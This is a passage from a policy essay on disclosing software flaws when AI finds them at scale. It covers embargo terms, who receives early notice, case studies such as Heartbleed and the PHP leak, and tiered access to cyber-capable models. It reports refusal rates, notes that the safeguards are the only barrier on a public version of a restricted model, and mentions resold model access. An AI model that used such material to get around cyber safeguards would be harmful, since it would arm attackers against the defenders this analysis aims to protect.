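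To warn operators directly, someone would first have to find them. *The CERT Guide to CVD* and similar guidance deal mainly with reports to suppliers. *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (2025) treats notifying website owners, hosting providers and network operators as a separate task, and reports that researchers still find it hard to get reliable contact details and deliver messages at scale. There would also be no hope of keeping the flaw secret among so many recipients. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems. If each had an illustrative one-in-5,000 chance of leaking the information on any given day, we would expect about ten leaks on the first day.

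The objection to this order is that it gives the least time to the organisations that need the most. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) calls them "trailing-edge organizations", which depend on old software, have too few security staff and install patches slowly. It cites a UK government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 19 percent had given any staff cybersecurity training in the past year. Such neglect has often been a reasonable risk, because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. AI increases the risk because each additional attack takes fewer resources, which makes small victims worth attacking, and because attacks begin sooner.

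Giving large companies early notice could increase the danger to small operators. The publication date depends partly on when the companies told early are ready, while small operators learn of the flaw only at publication, when attackers can also start writing exploits. By then many of the large targets are safe, so an attacker with a new exploit can use it mostly against organisations that are slow to patch.

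Small operators would be no safer if nobody heard early, because they would still learn of the flaw from the public announcement and their suppliers would be less prepared. Their complaint is more convincing when the needs of large companies prolong the embargo, because small operators then run vulnerable software for extra weeks and get only better-prepared suppliers in return.

Murphy and Stone's main example also suggests that many trailing-edge organisations would waste an earlier warning. In March 2017, the Apache project announced a flaw in Struts, a tool that the credit-reporting company Equifax used to build web applications. The US Department of Homeland Security alerted Equifax, which passed the warning around and finished patching within days, except for one old application that it had overlooked. Attackers got in through that application in May, went unnoticed for 76 days, and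 stole records on about 148 million Americans. Equifax was a large company with a security team, but it had no reliable list of the software it ran. A private warning in February would have gone to the same people, who would probably still have missed the old application.

### Protecting those who do not hear early

An operator needs no notice if its supplier installs the fix. Murphy and Stone note that vendors can patch cloud products much faster than customers patch software on their own premises. They also describe how relying on suppliers can fail. After the Heartbleed flaw of 2014, users could quickly update ordinary web servers, but those who ran industrial control systems or firewall managers had to wait weeks for the manufacturer to rebuild and test its product. If the manufacturer had gone out of business, the fix never came. Many hosting companies also regard flaws in a customer's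 web application as the customer's responsibility.

A managed security service, an outside firm that looks after other organisations' systems, can act on one warning for hundreds of small clients. Murphy and Stone want governments to provide or subsidise security services for organisations that have no in-house experts. This seems more promising than sending those organisations embargoed notices that their staff could not interpret. Such services are costly because every client's systems are different. A firm with access to hundreds of networks is also worth attacking.

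Many sectors also have information-sharing centres, through which hospitals, banks or utilities exchange warnings. A few analysts at a centre could learn of a flaw a week before it is made public, work out which of the sector's common products contain it, and have advice ready by then. This would help more than forwarding the embargoed warning to all the centre's members, which would tell thousands of people and be close to publishing it. The analysts could also tell the maintainers how much harm an attack on the sector might do, which the maintainers cannot judge alone. The smallest operators would benefit least, because they are probably the least likely to belong to a centre or to have someone who reads its advice.

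The remaining option is to give notice shortly before publication. In April 2026, cPanel, whose software many hosting companies use to manage websites, privately warned those companies of a flaw that let attackers bypass the login. The security site rfxn reports that the public CVE record and a working exploit from watchTowr Labs appeared about 27 hours later. That is long enough for a company with staff on call and automatic updates. But according to a later version of rfxn's account, the notice was at a public web address and escaped wide attention only because it was distributed through a feed for hosting companies. Rfxn's records also suggest that attackers were probing servers from 11 April, more than two weeks before the warning.

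A day's notice helps less when attackers already know about the flaw, and a hospital with one IT manager might spend that day finding out whether it has the affected software.

### Heartbleed and the role of friendship

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, an encryption library that a large share of websites used. It let anyone on the internet read pieces of a server's memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys. Google found it on or before 21 March 2014 and told OpenSSL on 1 April, according to *Heartbleed Disclosure Timeline Revealed*, bennyboy64's summary on the discussion site Slashdot of a Sydney Morning Herald timeline. The security firm Codenomicon found the flaw independently on 3 April, and OpenSSL made it public on 7 April.

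Some companies learned of Heartbleed earlier through personal contacts. The Verge Today's *How do you fix two thirds of the web in secret* reports that an engineer at CloudFlare received a message from a friend asking for an encryption key. Once they had a secure channel and a non-disclosure agreement, the friend explained the flaw. Facebook received a similar message and patched its services. Akamai, which delivers content for many large websites, also knew. *Heartbleed Sparks 'Responsible' Disclosure Debate*, by bennyboy64, recounts that Cisco, Juniper, Amazon Web Services, Twitter and Yahoo did not know.

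The distributors were not much better off than the public. Red Hat alerted SUSE, Debian, FreeBSD and AltLinux only a few hours before the announcement. *OpenSSL 1.0.1 TLS/DTLS hearbeat information disclosure CVE-2014-0160* (Danen, 2014) quotes an email exchange in which Yves-Alexis Perez recalled that Red Hat's message contained no detail and gave 9 April as the release date. OpenSSL then published two days early, reportedly because of a warning from Finland's cybersecurity agency. Nobody knew who had told the agency, so OpenSSL could no longer count on the flaw staying secret.

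CloudFlare and Akamai were good choices on each of the five criteria except perhaps time, because both handled traffic for many other companies. Facebook protected only its own users, but it had more than a billion. If that was enough, Amazon Web Services should have qualified too, since it hosted servers for many businesses. Cisco and Juniper had a strong claim based on time, because they had to rebuild the software in equipment on their customers' networks.

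OpenAI's rule about comparable organisations would have put Amazon on the list with the others, but it would not have created more time. Google reported the flaw to OpenSSL only six days before publication, and Codenomicon found it independently within two days of that report. With rediscovery that fast, the maintainers would have needed a list of recipients before anyone found the flaw.

Experts also accused Google of playing favourites and withholding news of the flaw from rivals such as Yahoo, the Illawarra Mercury reported, and Willy Susilo of the University of Wollongong called the company "very selfish". The complaint about Yahoo is fairly weak, because Yahoo could not have repaired OpenSSL for everyone else. The delay in telling OpenSSL is harder to defend. For at least 11 days, Google could protect its own servers while OpenSSL's maintainers did not know about the flaw. Google may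 have needed some of that time to understand the flaw and prepare a fix, but the maintainers could have helped with both.

### Meltdown, Spectre and the Chinese customers

Meltdown and Spectre were processor design flaws that let one program read another's data. On a shared cloud server, one customer might have been able to read another's secrets. Google Project Zero reported the problem to Intel, AMD and Arm in June 2017, and the companies planned to publish on 9 January 2018. Outsiders noticed unusual changes to the Linux kernel and began to guess the reason, so the companies published on 3 January instead.

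Later that month, The Wall Street Journal reported that Intel had told a small group of customers, including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba, before it told the US government. The Department of Homeland Security learned of the flaws from the news. Intel told Congress that it had informed only companies that could help it protect users and that it had seen no sign of attacks.

Intel's choice of customers makes sense when judged by protective role. Lenovo had to deliver updates for its computers, and Alibaba ran one of the world's largest clouds. The US government could not have supplied either kind of fix. But the same test would have favoured some parties that Intel left out. CERT/CC first advised the public to replace affected processors, then changed its advice to installing updates. With a few days' notice, it could have given better advice from the start. Smaller cloud hosts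 were in much the same position as Amazon, Google and Microsoft but did not have months to prepare. After publication, several of them, including Scaleway, OVH and Packet, set up a shared chat channel to work out what to do.

The security concern was that China's government might learn of the flaws through Lenovo or Alibaba and use them for spying before other countries could defend themselves. No public evidence shows that this happened, but the concern was reasonable. It has since become more serious, because a Chinese company that is willing to keep a flaw secret may now be legally unable to. Since 2021, China has required makers of network products to report flaws in them to its industry ministry within two days.

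Excluding Chinese companies also puts people at risk who have done nothing to forfeit protection, such as the patients and customers of hospitals and banks in China that run on Alibaba's servers. Some businesses outside China use those servers too. A compromise would be to tell such companies only when the patch is finished and they need just a few days to install it. This would leave less time for spying, but it would have been difficult in 2017 because cloud companies needed months to test changes that slowed their machines.

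### Rivals and foreign operators

Early notice is commercially valuable. A hosting company that learns of a flaw a week early can tell customers they were protected the day it became public, while its competitors are still fixing it. A security vendor can sell protection that others cannot yet offer. If this happens often, customers have a reason to move to companies big enough to get early notice, which makes those companies bigger still. Moving may be a good choice for an individual hospital, but it leaves more hospitals depending on the same few hosts.

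The finder of a flaw has the greatest advantage because it knows about the flaw before anyone decides whom to tell. Under its 2025 disclosure policy, OpenAI checks whether it uses the affected product itself and brings in the appropriate internal teams if it does. This is sensible because leaving a known flaw in a service with hundreds of millions of users would keep them at risk. But an AI company that finds thousands of flaws would have a lasting head start over its competitors without passing any of the tests it sets for other recipients. It could reduce the unfairness by reporting each flaw to the maintainers before repairing its own systems, or at least on the same day. When maintainers tell outside recipients, they could notify direct competitors at the same time and publish the list of recipients afterwards.

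Some people think no one should be told first. On the Hacker News forum, tptacek recalled having to scramble when the researcher Tavis Ormandy published Zenbleed, a flaw in AMD processors. tptacek did not blame Ormandy, and preferred scrambling to having information hidden "while designated elites perform a process". This is a fair criticism of how Heartbleed was handled, because personal connections did so much to determine who heard early. But although immediate publication tells everyone at once, a cloud host can respond within the hour while a hospital whose supplier has no patch can't. The hospital may be safer if its supplier hears a week before it does.

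Operators outside the main technology countries have the least influence over any of this. OpenAI's account of the PHP case names three American government bodies and refers to the rest of the world as international partners. A country without such a partner depends on global distributors, which are fairly even-handed. A hospital in Nairobi can download Debian's patched package at the same moment as one in Chicago. But a hospital may install the patch later if it comes out while its staff are asleep. The PHP patches came out at about 14:00 UTC, which was seven in the morning in California, four in the afternoon in Berlin and eleven at night in Tokyo.

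## What recipients are given and what they must promise

Suppose the maintainers in the last example decide to tell the cloud host a week ahead and the grid operator a day ahead. They must also decide how much to tell each one. OpenAI's rule is to give recipients the information their job requires, and a host that has to install a patch needs far more than an operator that will only close a gateway.

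### From a warning to a working exploit

A sender can share six things, which the table puts roughly in order of how much a leak would help an attacker.

| What the sender shares | What the recipient can do with it | Who needs it early | What an attacker learns from a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning that an update is coming | Put staff on call, find affected machines | Operators | Which program to search |
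| Mitigation | Block or switch off the vulnerable part | Operators, cloud hosts | Which feature contains the flaw |
| Signs of attack | Detect attempts and past break-ins | Security vendors, monitoring teams | Roughly what a malicious request looks like |
| Patch | Remove the flaw | Distributors, cloud hosts | Which lines of code are at fault |
| Technical details | Write firewall rules, adapt the patch to old versions | Maintainers, distributors, security vendors | How an attack works |
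| Proof of concept | Test whether a patch or a rule works | Maintainers, a few security vendors | An attack that may need little more work |

Some recipients don't need the more dangerous items. The grid operator can act on a mitigation within a day, but it has no use for a proof of concept and probably wouldn't risk running one near its control room. Maintainers need nearly everything because they have to check whether the report is true. OpenAI's reports to them typically include a summary of the impact, the affected versions and, where possible, steps to reproduce the flaw or a proof of concept. Some also include a ready-made test environment.

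AI has reduced the differences between the last three rows. If a model can turn a patch into an exploit, withholding the proof of concept while sharing the patch adds little safety. Openwall lets reporters withhold an exploit for up to 30 days after publication and suggests basing the delay on how long others would need to write one. Writing an exploit for a browser engine flaw may now take less than a day.

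Mitigations are valuable because patching is slow. Microsoft's *Vulnerability shielding*, a November 2026 post on the blog of its security product Defender, reports that 38 percent of critical exposures from its monthly patches remain open for more than five days. But a precise mitigation reveals where the flaw is. An attacker who sees an instruction to reject requests with a certain malformed header can almost work out what to send. An instruction to block all outside access to a server reveals very little, but following it disrupts much more.

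Even a bare warning can be enough for someone with a good model to find the flaw, as Chainguard's overnight discovery of the PHP flaw suggests. A searcher who could examine one project a night would need nearly three years to cover the thousand that Anthropic scanned, but only one night if they knew the flaw was in PHP. The searcher also learns from the warning that a serious flaw exists, and so has reason to try again if the first search fails.

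A sender can make a warning less revealing by leaving out the product's name. A sector's information-sharing centre might ask hospitals to have staff ready on Thursday for an urgent change to internet-facing servers. The hospitals could not look for the affected machines in advance, but those with a good inventory could find them quickly on the day. Fixed release dates also help. Microsoft is known to publish patches once a month, so news that some are coming reveals nothing. PHP has a four-week release cycle, and the forum user who started the public leak wanted to tell people who follow that cycle that this release was urgent, according to Tom's Hardware.

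### The terms of an embargo

Openwall's policy for its list of Linux distributions is public and unusually complete, so it illustrates the typical clauses well.

The confidentiality clause forbids members to publish the information, share it or even hint at it beyond those who need to know, unless the reporter explicitly agrees. The duty ends on the agreed date, or earlier if others have published substantially everything. AI has made the ban on hints much more important. But the clause binds only the list's members, not the person who reported the flaw. Chainguard's tip came from one of the original researchers, according to Barnes, so such a clause would not have prevented it. Finders should therefore make the same promise as recipients.

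Openwall admits distributions as members but subscribes named individuals, each with a personal encryption key, and does not accept group addresses. A subscriber must get a colleague to agree to the same terms before telling them about a report. These rules keep strangers with access to a shared mailbox from reading the reports and give investigators a short list of people to ask after a leak. The earlier leak model was too simple because it ignored how many people each member tells, and a company that tells 20 engineers is a bigger risk than one that tells two. Encryption does not cover subject lines, so Openwall advises reporters not to use them for sensitive information, which now arguably includes the name of the affected program.

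For onward sharing, many organisations use the Traffic Light Protocol, in which the sender labels a message to show how far it may travel. A Serbian government guide, *TLP (Traffic Light Protocol)*, gives short definitions of the labels:

- **RED:** only the recipient may have the information.
- **AMBER+STRICT:** the recipient may share it within its own organisation.
- **AMBER:** the recipient may also share it with clients, where necessary.
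- **GREEN:** the recipient may share it with the whole community, but not through public channels.
- **CLEAR:** anyone may have it.

These labels state an expectation and are not a contract. The standard, FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 (TLP 2.0)*, says that the protocol is not a "control marking" and that its designers did not intend it for licensing terms or rules on handling and encryption. AMBER is also a loose restriction when the recipient has many clients. The security vendor in the earlier example could argue that all 20,000 of its customers needed to know. CERT.br (2022), Brazil's national response team, listed how to keep AMBER from becoming GREEN in practice among the protocol's unresolved issues. Openwall avoids the problem by adding a rule to AMBER that members may not tell their customers or even the rest of their own organisation.

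A label is also easy to lose when people pass on news in conversation. Tom's Hardware reports that the forum user in the PHP case said a contact had told them there was no embargo. The restriction that recipients had agreed to was lost before the news reached the public forum.

Permitted use is separate from secrecy, since a company could keep a flaw secret and still use it to break into a rival or sell an attack tool. When Openwall's members use their emergency right to protect their own essential systems, their changes must reveal as little as possible. They may not send customers a fix early, even an unexplained one, because an attacker who is a customer could compare it with the old version to find the flaw.

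This ban is harder to justify for a security vendor that protects others. A firewall rule helps only those who have it, and the vendor may want to switch it on before the patch comes out. The risk depends on where the rule runs. If the vendor sends it to equipment on customers' premises, any customer can study it. If the rule stays on the vendor's own servers, attackers have to guess what it blocks by sending requests and watching the responses, which is slower but can still work. It would be reasonable to permit early rules only on the vendor's own servers and to ask the vendor to make them broader than the flaw requires.

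The terms must also state what evidence of exploitation permits early release. "Exploitation in the wild" is too vague, as the dispute over the PHP embargo showed. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October. If anyone had noticed the first tailored request that day, a rule that released everything at such a request could have ended the embargo four days early, while distributors were still preparing. Break-ins are easy to miss, and a rule that required a confirmed one would not have ended the embargo early, because the first dated break-ins, on the firewalls, came after the release.

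It would be better to match the response to the evidence. General scanning for PHP would change nothing. If requests tailored to the secret flaw appeared, the group would have to meet within hours and decide whether to warn operators. Confirmation of a break-in, or that an outsider had a working exploit, would trigger the release of whatever was ready.

Somebody has to make that decision, and Openwall leaves most such choices to the reporter. In a larger group, the maintainer usually knows best whether the patch works, but may be asleep when the evidence arrives. The terms could name a deputy and a channel for urgent messages, and allow a recipient to act if it gets no answer within a set time, perhaps two hours. Such a rule would at least have made clear whether Chainguard had consulted the right people.

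### Microsoft's Active Protections Program

Microsoft's Active Protections Program (MAPP) gives security companies early information about flaws in Microsoft's products so they can protect customers who have not yet installed the patches. Its history shows how hard it is to establish whether a recipient has broken its promise.

According to Microsoft, members receive technical details and sometimes a proof of concept or other test material. To join, a company must sign a non-disclosure agreement, sell security products that actively protect Microsoft's customers, and show that it can keep the data safe. It may not make tools for attacking networks, including those that professional testers use. Microsoft also requires it to write its own protections, report back 10 and 30 days after each release, and disclose any duty to report flaws to third parties. Under the older terms, Microsoft gave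 ordinary members the information 24 hours before the monthly patches and gave more experienced members the information five days before. A third, invitation-only group helped test the guidance.

In July 2025, attackers broke into more than 400 government agencies and companies, including the agency that maintains US nuclear weapons, through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents within an organisation. Microsoft blamed hackers working for the Chinese state, according to Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025). Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw* reports that Microsoft identified two groups linked to the Chinese state and a third based in China.

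The suspicion of a leak rests on timing. Microsoft found that the hackers were exploiting SharePoint as early as 7 July, the day before it released its patch, according to ProPublica. MSPoweruser's *Microsoft Probes MAPP Leak After Chinese Hackers Exploit SharePoint Flaws* reports that attackers began probing servers only hours after some MAPP members received the details. This fits the programme's schedule, under which ordinary members would have been told on 7 July.

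The break-ins have other possible explanations. A researcher from the company Viettel demonstrated the main flaw in May at Pwn2Own, a hacking contest in Berlin, and won $100,000. Anyone following the contest could have learned that SharePoint contained a serious flaw, which would make it worth searching for. The break-ins after 8 July could also have happened without a leak, because by then attackers could study the patch. They found a way around it, so Microsoft had to issue a stronger one.

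Microsoft investigated a possible leak, but when it announced new restrictions in August 2025, its spokesman, David Cuddy, would not discuss the findings and spoke of "multiple working theories on the cause". The leak remains unconfirmed. Microsoft also suspected at least two Chinese members of leaking details of flaws in its Exchange mail servers before a global hacking campaign in 2021, but this is unconfirmed too. In 2012, it publicly accused the Chinese company Hangzhou DPtech of breaching its non-disclosure agreement and exposing a major Windows flaw.

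The restrictions apply to members in countries, including China, that require them to report flaws to the government. Those members no longer receive proofs of concept. Claims Journal reports that Microsoft planned to send them a general written description at the same time as the patches. Under the current terms, Microsoft sends them general information six hours before the patches. Members without such a duty can still learn of flaws 24 hours or five days ahead.

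China's two-day reporting duty may not cover a flaw that a company learned about from Microsoft rather than finding itself. Even if it does, a member told 24 hours before the patches came out could have used the full two days and obeyed the law without telling the ministry anything before publication. The legal conflict was therefore greatest for members with five days' notice. But a company may report sooner than the law requires, and Dakota Cary, a consultant at the security company SentinelOne, argues that Chinese members have to respond to incentives from their government. The new terms address the risk of early reporting by shortening the notice and removing its most dangerous part.

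The restrictions are not evidence that a Chinese member leaked the SharePoint flaws. Eugenio Benincasa, who studies Chinese cyberattacks at ETH Zurich, thinks Microsoft was probably under pressure to act because of the attention on China's operations. The restrictions are defensible even without proof of a leak, since they burden Microsoft little and a leak could be very damaging. However, customers of the affected security companies may not be protected until after attacks have begun.

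### Approvals tied to evidence, recipients and text

Microsoft's terms limit what members do with information. In October 2026, the PHP case prompted a proposal to place controls on senders too. In *PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure*, Syed and Khan (2026) worry that approval for one disclosure could be used to send a different one. An engineer might add a recipient, paste an exploit into an approved warning, or send the warning after new tests have changed what is known about the flaw. This is more likely when AI tools draft the messages and suggest the recipients.

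In this system, a person approves one action for one version of a case. The approval lists the recipients, an expiry date and the version of the rules in force. It also includes digital fingerprints of the evidence and of the exact text, which are short codes that change if anyone alters the files. Before a message goes out, a program checks that everything matches, and any material change cancels the approval. AI may summarise evidence or draft a patch, but it cannot sign for a person or alter an embargo.

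The amount of evidence required depends on the action. A private report to a maintainer needs only credible observations and one responsible reviewer, so the system does not hold up early warnings. A public advisory needs stronger evidence and several signatures. For the strictest check, a tester j from an independent organisation must confirm the flaw by this rule:

D<sub>j</sub> = V<sub>j</sub> and not N<sub>j</sub> and not F<sub>j</sub>

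V means the attack's effect appears on the vulnerable version, N means it also appears with harmless input, and F means it still appears on the fixed version. The flaw counts as confirmed (D) only if V is true and both N and F are false. Without this comparison, a tester might mistake an ordinary crash for a successful attack.

Syed and Khan tested a prototype on 675 constructed requests, of which 25 were valid and 650 each contained one deliberate fault. The full system accepted all the valid requests and rejected all the invalid ones. They then removed six safeguards one at a time:

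| Safeguard removed | What it guards against | Invalid requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Independent testers | One organisation posing as several | 50 |
| Comparison tests | Mistaking another effect for the flaw | 75 |
| Match with the evidence | Approval based on other evidence | 25 |
| Match with the recipients | Sending to people nobody approved | 25 |
| Match with the text | Sending something nobody approved | 25 |
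| Check for withdrawal | Using approvals from a revoked identity | 50 |

The 675 requests are 27 scenarios with 25 copies of each, and the copies differ only in the identities involved. Comparison tests scored 75 because the designers wrote three scenarios that depend on them, so these numbers do not rank the safeguards by importance. The results show that the program enforces its own rules and that none of the six safeguards is redundant. Nobody has tried the system in a real disclosure, and Syed and Khan do not claim that it would have prevented the early attempts against PHP.

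The system probably would not have prevented the leak either. The tip to Chainguard could be sent, and the forum post published, without anyone's approval, and Syed and Khan accept that legitimate recipients can leak what they receive. The system might have caught Calif's accidental video if Calif had used the system for its own publications. A signed record of messages could also have settled who knew about Chainguard's decision, and when. But in the last two days of the PHP embargo the facts changed by the hour, and each material change would have required new approvals from people who had hardly slept. Syed and Khan provide for a shorter emergency notice that one person on call can approve, and propose a trial to measure the extra work.

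### What happens to a recipient that breaks its promise

The usual penalty for breaking these promises is exclusion from later notices. Microsoft can suspend or expel members that fall short of its requirements. Openwall requires a member that causes a leak to report it at once, investigate it, and tell the list how far the information spread and how the member will prevent another leak. A non-disclosure agreement may also let the sender sue, but the sender would have to prove who leaked the flaw and how much harm resulted.

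Exclusion deters a recipient if

pV > G

where G is what the recipient gains by breaking its promise, V is the value of the future notices it would lose, and p is the chance that the sender identifies it and expels it. AI reduces both p and V. An accused company can more plausibly answer that someone else found the flaw independently, and a company with a good model can find some of the flaws itself. If each of these effects cuts its term by half, the deterrent falls to a quarter of what it was.

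The number of disclosures further weakens the threat of exclusion. Barnes reports that Dan Lorenc says Chainguard has been working through hundreds of disclosures a day. A company handling that many would lose little if one project stopped notifying it. Projects could agree to exclude the same offenders, but a shared blacklist would give its keepers considerable power and would need an appeals process.

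Exclusion can also hurt the offender's customers. If a list expelled a large distributor, hospitals that use its software would get their patches later. The distributor knows this, so the threat is not very credible. Smaller penalties are more credible. A sender could cut an offender's notice from five days to six hours, or give it the patch without the proof of concept, much as Microsoft now does for members with reporting duties. AI companies may have a stronger threat because they could withdraw the model a recipient uses to find flaws.

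The best reply is that finding a flaw replaces only part of what a notice provides. Chainguard searched PHP because someone had told it to, and an excluded company would not know which of a thousand projects to search that night. It would also have to write its own patch. Even with the finders' help, the PHP team needed ten weeks to repair the flaw, and an outsider's hurried fix could easily break customers' websites or leave part of the flaw in place. Exclusion therefore still hurts companies with customers to protect. But it does little to deter a recipient that wants the flaw for an attack, because that recipient needs neither a good patch nor a good reputation and may want only a single notice.

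## Early access to the AI models that find flaws

An AI company can threaten to revoke a misbehaving recipient's access to a model only because the model isn't available to everyone. The companies with the strongest cyber models release them in stages. A few chosen defenders get a model first, then a larger group that passes checks, and finally the public gets a version with the most dangerous abilities blocked. Policy researchers call the general strategy differential access, which means arranging who can use a capability so that defenders benefit from it more than attackers do.

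### The case for a head start

The argument for staged access assumes that the model helps both attackers and defenders. If it helped only defenders, the company could release it to everyone, and if it helped only attackers, nobody should have it. Few people dispute the assumption, because attackers and defenders both start by looking for flaws. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could lead to a patch or to an attack.

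Defenders must also be able to act during the head start. In the earlier example, 100 days passed between the discovery of the library flaw and the water utility installing the fix. If attackers got a comparable model 120 days after the researcher did, the utility would install fixes in time only for flaws she found in the first 20 days. A browser that updates itself would get far more fixes in time. Fixing a flaw prevents an attack only if attackers would otherwise have found that flaw. If defenders found half of the flaws that attackers were going to find, and operators installed a quarter of those fixes in time, the head start would remove an eighth of the danger, however many flaws defenders found in total.

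Access also has to stay with the defenders. At the leak rate assumed earlier, one in 5,000 per recipient per day, one of 200 organisations would lose control of an account about every 25 days. Losing an account is less alarming than leaking a flaw, because the AI company can monitor how the account is used and cut it off. But Britain's NCSC has already linked some attacks to illegally resold access to commercial models.

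Finally, the head start lasts only if no rival releases an equally capable open model, because anyone could download that model and remove its safeguards. A competitor that also limits access does little harm to the head start.

### Keystone defenders and other candidates

A developer can promote a model, manage access to it or deny access by default. Promotion means trying to get as many defenders as possible to use the model, and it suits a model that is no more dangerous than what attackers can already download. Managed access sorts users into tiers. A large operating-system company might get a model that will carry out a whole simulated attack, a small security firm might get one that will demonstrate a flaw but not plan a campaign, and everyone else might get one that refuses to do either. Under denial by default, only a handful of organisations get access. The developer could also keep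 the model to itself and run it for others, for instance by attacking a power company's network with the company's permission and giving it the results.

Stricter settings reduce misuse, but they can also keep most defenders from using models like these. If attackers then steal or build one, those defenders will be unprepared for the new attacks.

The most important criteria for choosing defenders are how much depends on them and how well they can use and protect the model. Keystone defenders score high on both. They include makers of operating systems, large cloud companies, major security vendors and national cyber agencies. One fix by a keystone defender can protect millions of people who never use the model. Many power and water operators are just as critical but lack the staff to use a model safely, so they need help as well as access. Little depends directly on independent researchers,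 but they have the skill to find flaws in widely used software.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave keystone defenders access to Mythos Preview first. When it launched Project Glasswing in April 2026, it named eleven outside partners: the cloud companies Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the device maker Apple; the chip makers Nvidia and Broadcom; the network or security companies Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised the participants free use of the model worth as much as $100 million, and said it would donate $4 million to groups that work on the security of open-source software.

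In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, and each had to meet its security requirements before getting access. The new partners covered power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, which had little presence in the first group. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. No American water utility serves nearly that many, so a threshold of that size favours the companies that supply utilities, and many of the new partners were suppliers.

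Anthropic also monitors use. Its terms for *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the current model in the series, require customers by default to let it keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring. This makes misuse easier to investigate, but the stored data may describe unpatched flaws, which would be valuable to a thief. Anthropic is preparing a version that keeps the data on the customer's own systems and runs automated checks there. Until then, some customers who were already exempt from data storage can remain exempt.

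Most of the first partners each found hundreds of serious flaws within a month. Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and judged the rate of false alarms better than that of human testers. Anthropic has not said how many of the partners' ten thousand serious flaws had been confirmed or fixed by then, and said that detailed descriptions would put users at risk while patches were still spreading. The ten thousand figure is therefore a count of what partners reported finding, and is weak evidence of how much safer their users became.

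### OpenAI's identity checks

Two months before Glasswing, OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, which grants access based on who users are and whether their work is legitimate, rather than on how many people depend on them. Researchers who needed a more permissive model could apply to a higher, invitation-only level. OpenAI expected many companies to offer capable cyber models soon, including some that anyone could download, and wanted defenders to be using its models before then. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026), which announced a larger programme in June, argued that such capabilities "should not be concentrated in the hands of a few".

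Daybreak now combines OpenAI's cyber models, security tools and access rules. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers, both open to individuals and organisations. Daybreak Blue removes system-level filters from general models for work such as code review, malware analysis and incident response. Daybreak Red offers specialised models to people who research flaws, develop exploits or test defences. OpenAI verifies applicants' identities, requires legal statements about their work and monitors what they do. Since 1 September, individual members have also had to use a hardware security key, a small device that makes stolen passwords much less useful.

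Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had been running into high refusal rates. OpenAI tested how often its models would carry out advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model, completed 1.5 percent of these requests with its usual safeguards and 2 percent in the Daybreak Blue tier. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available in the Daybreak Red tier, completed 95 percent. For the work that most resembles an attack, almost all the protection therefore comes from controlling who can use Daybreak Red.

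Identity checks can open access to many more people than hand-picked partnerships can, including skilled researchers without a famous employer. But confirming who someone is doesn't show what that person will do, and criminals can bribe or hack a verified user. A company can examine 200 partners more closely, but this leaves out nearly everyone else. Anthropic itself expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need advanced cyber tools.

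The two companies' access policies have since become more alike. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced in October that security professionals could apply for one of three levels of access, each including Anthropic's most capable models. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber only to selected organisations that were already in Daybreak Red. According to TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber* (2026), these organisations needed further approval, and the other Daybreak Red customers were to get access later.

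The main levels in December 2026 are as follows.

| Company and level | Who can enter | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, public models | Anyone | Claude models that block most cyber work |
| Anthropic, Claude Security | Business customers on Enterprise plans | Mythos 5.2 scans their own code and returns findings and suggested patches |
| Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program (three levels) | Security teams that apply and pass vetting | Fewer blocks and direct use of Mythos models |
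| OpenAI, public models | Anyone | General models with filters on cyber requests |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Approved people and organisations doing defensive work | General models with fewer filters |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Approved people and organisations doing advanced research or testing | Specialised cyber models |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Cyber | Selected Daybreak Red organisations with extra approval | The newest specialised model |

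Anthropic was still working with the US government to add Glasswing partners in August, but it now directs security teams that want Mythos 5.2 to the Cyber Verification Program.

Claude Fable 5.2, which is available to the public, is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards. An attacker who found a reliable way around those safeguards would have the restricted abilities without being vetted. Limiting these abilities to defenders therefore depends on how well the safeguards work as well as on the vetting.

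### More flaws found than fixed

The results from open-source projects are much more detailed than those from Glasswing's partners. By 22 May 2026, Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Of the 1,752 that reviewers had checked, about nine in ten were real, but only 1,094 were as serious as the model had rated them. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers and had another 827 waiting to be reported, so a queue had formed before the findings reached maintainers.

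Anthropic counted flaws of every severity on its public dashboard in May, and Anthropic updated the totals in November:

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects with reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a known patch doubled from 6 to 12 percent, while the number without one tripled. Over those 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and learned of about three patches a day. Some flaws had no known patch because they had only recently been reported, but that explains only part of the gap. Even if all 629 known patches had fixed the oldest reported flaws, 967 of the flaws reported by 22 May would still have had no known patch more than five months later. The real number of unfixed flaws may be lower,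 because Anthropic misses some patches that maintainers release without an advisory. It also sent 1,129 of those early reports without checking them first, so some may not describe real flaws.

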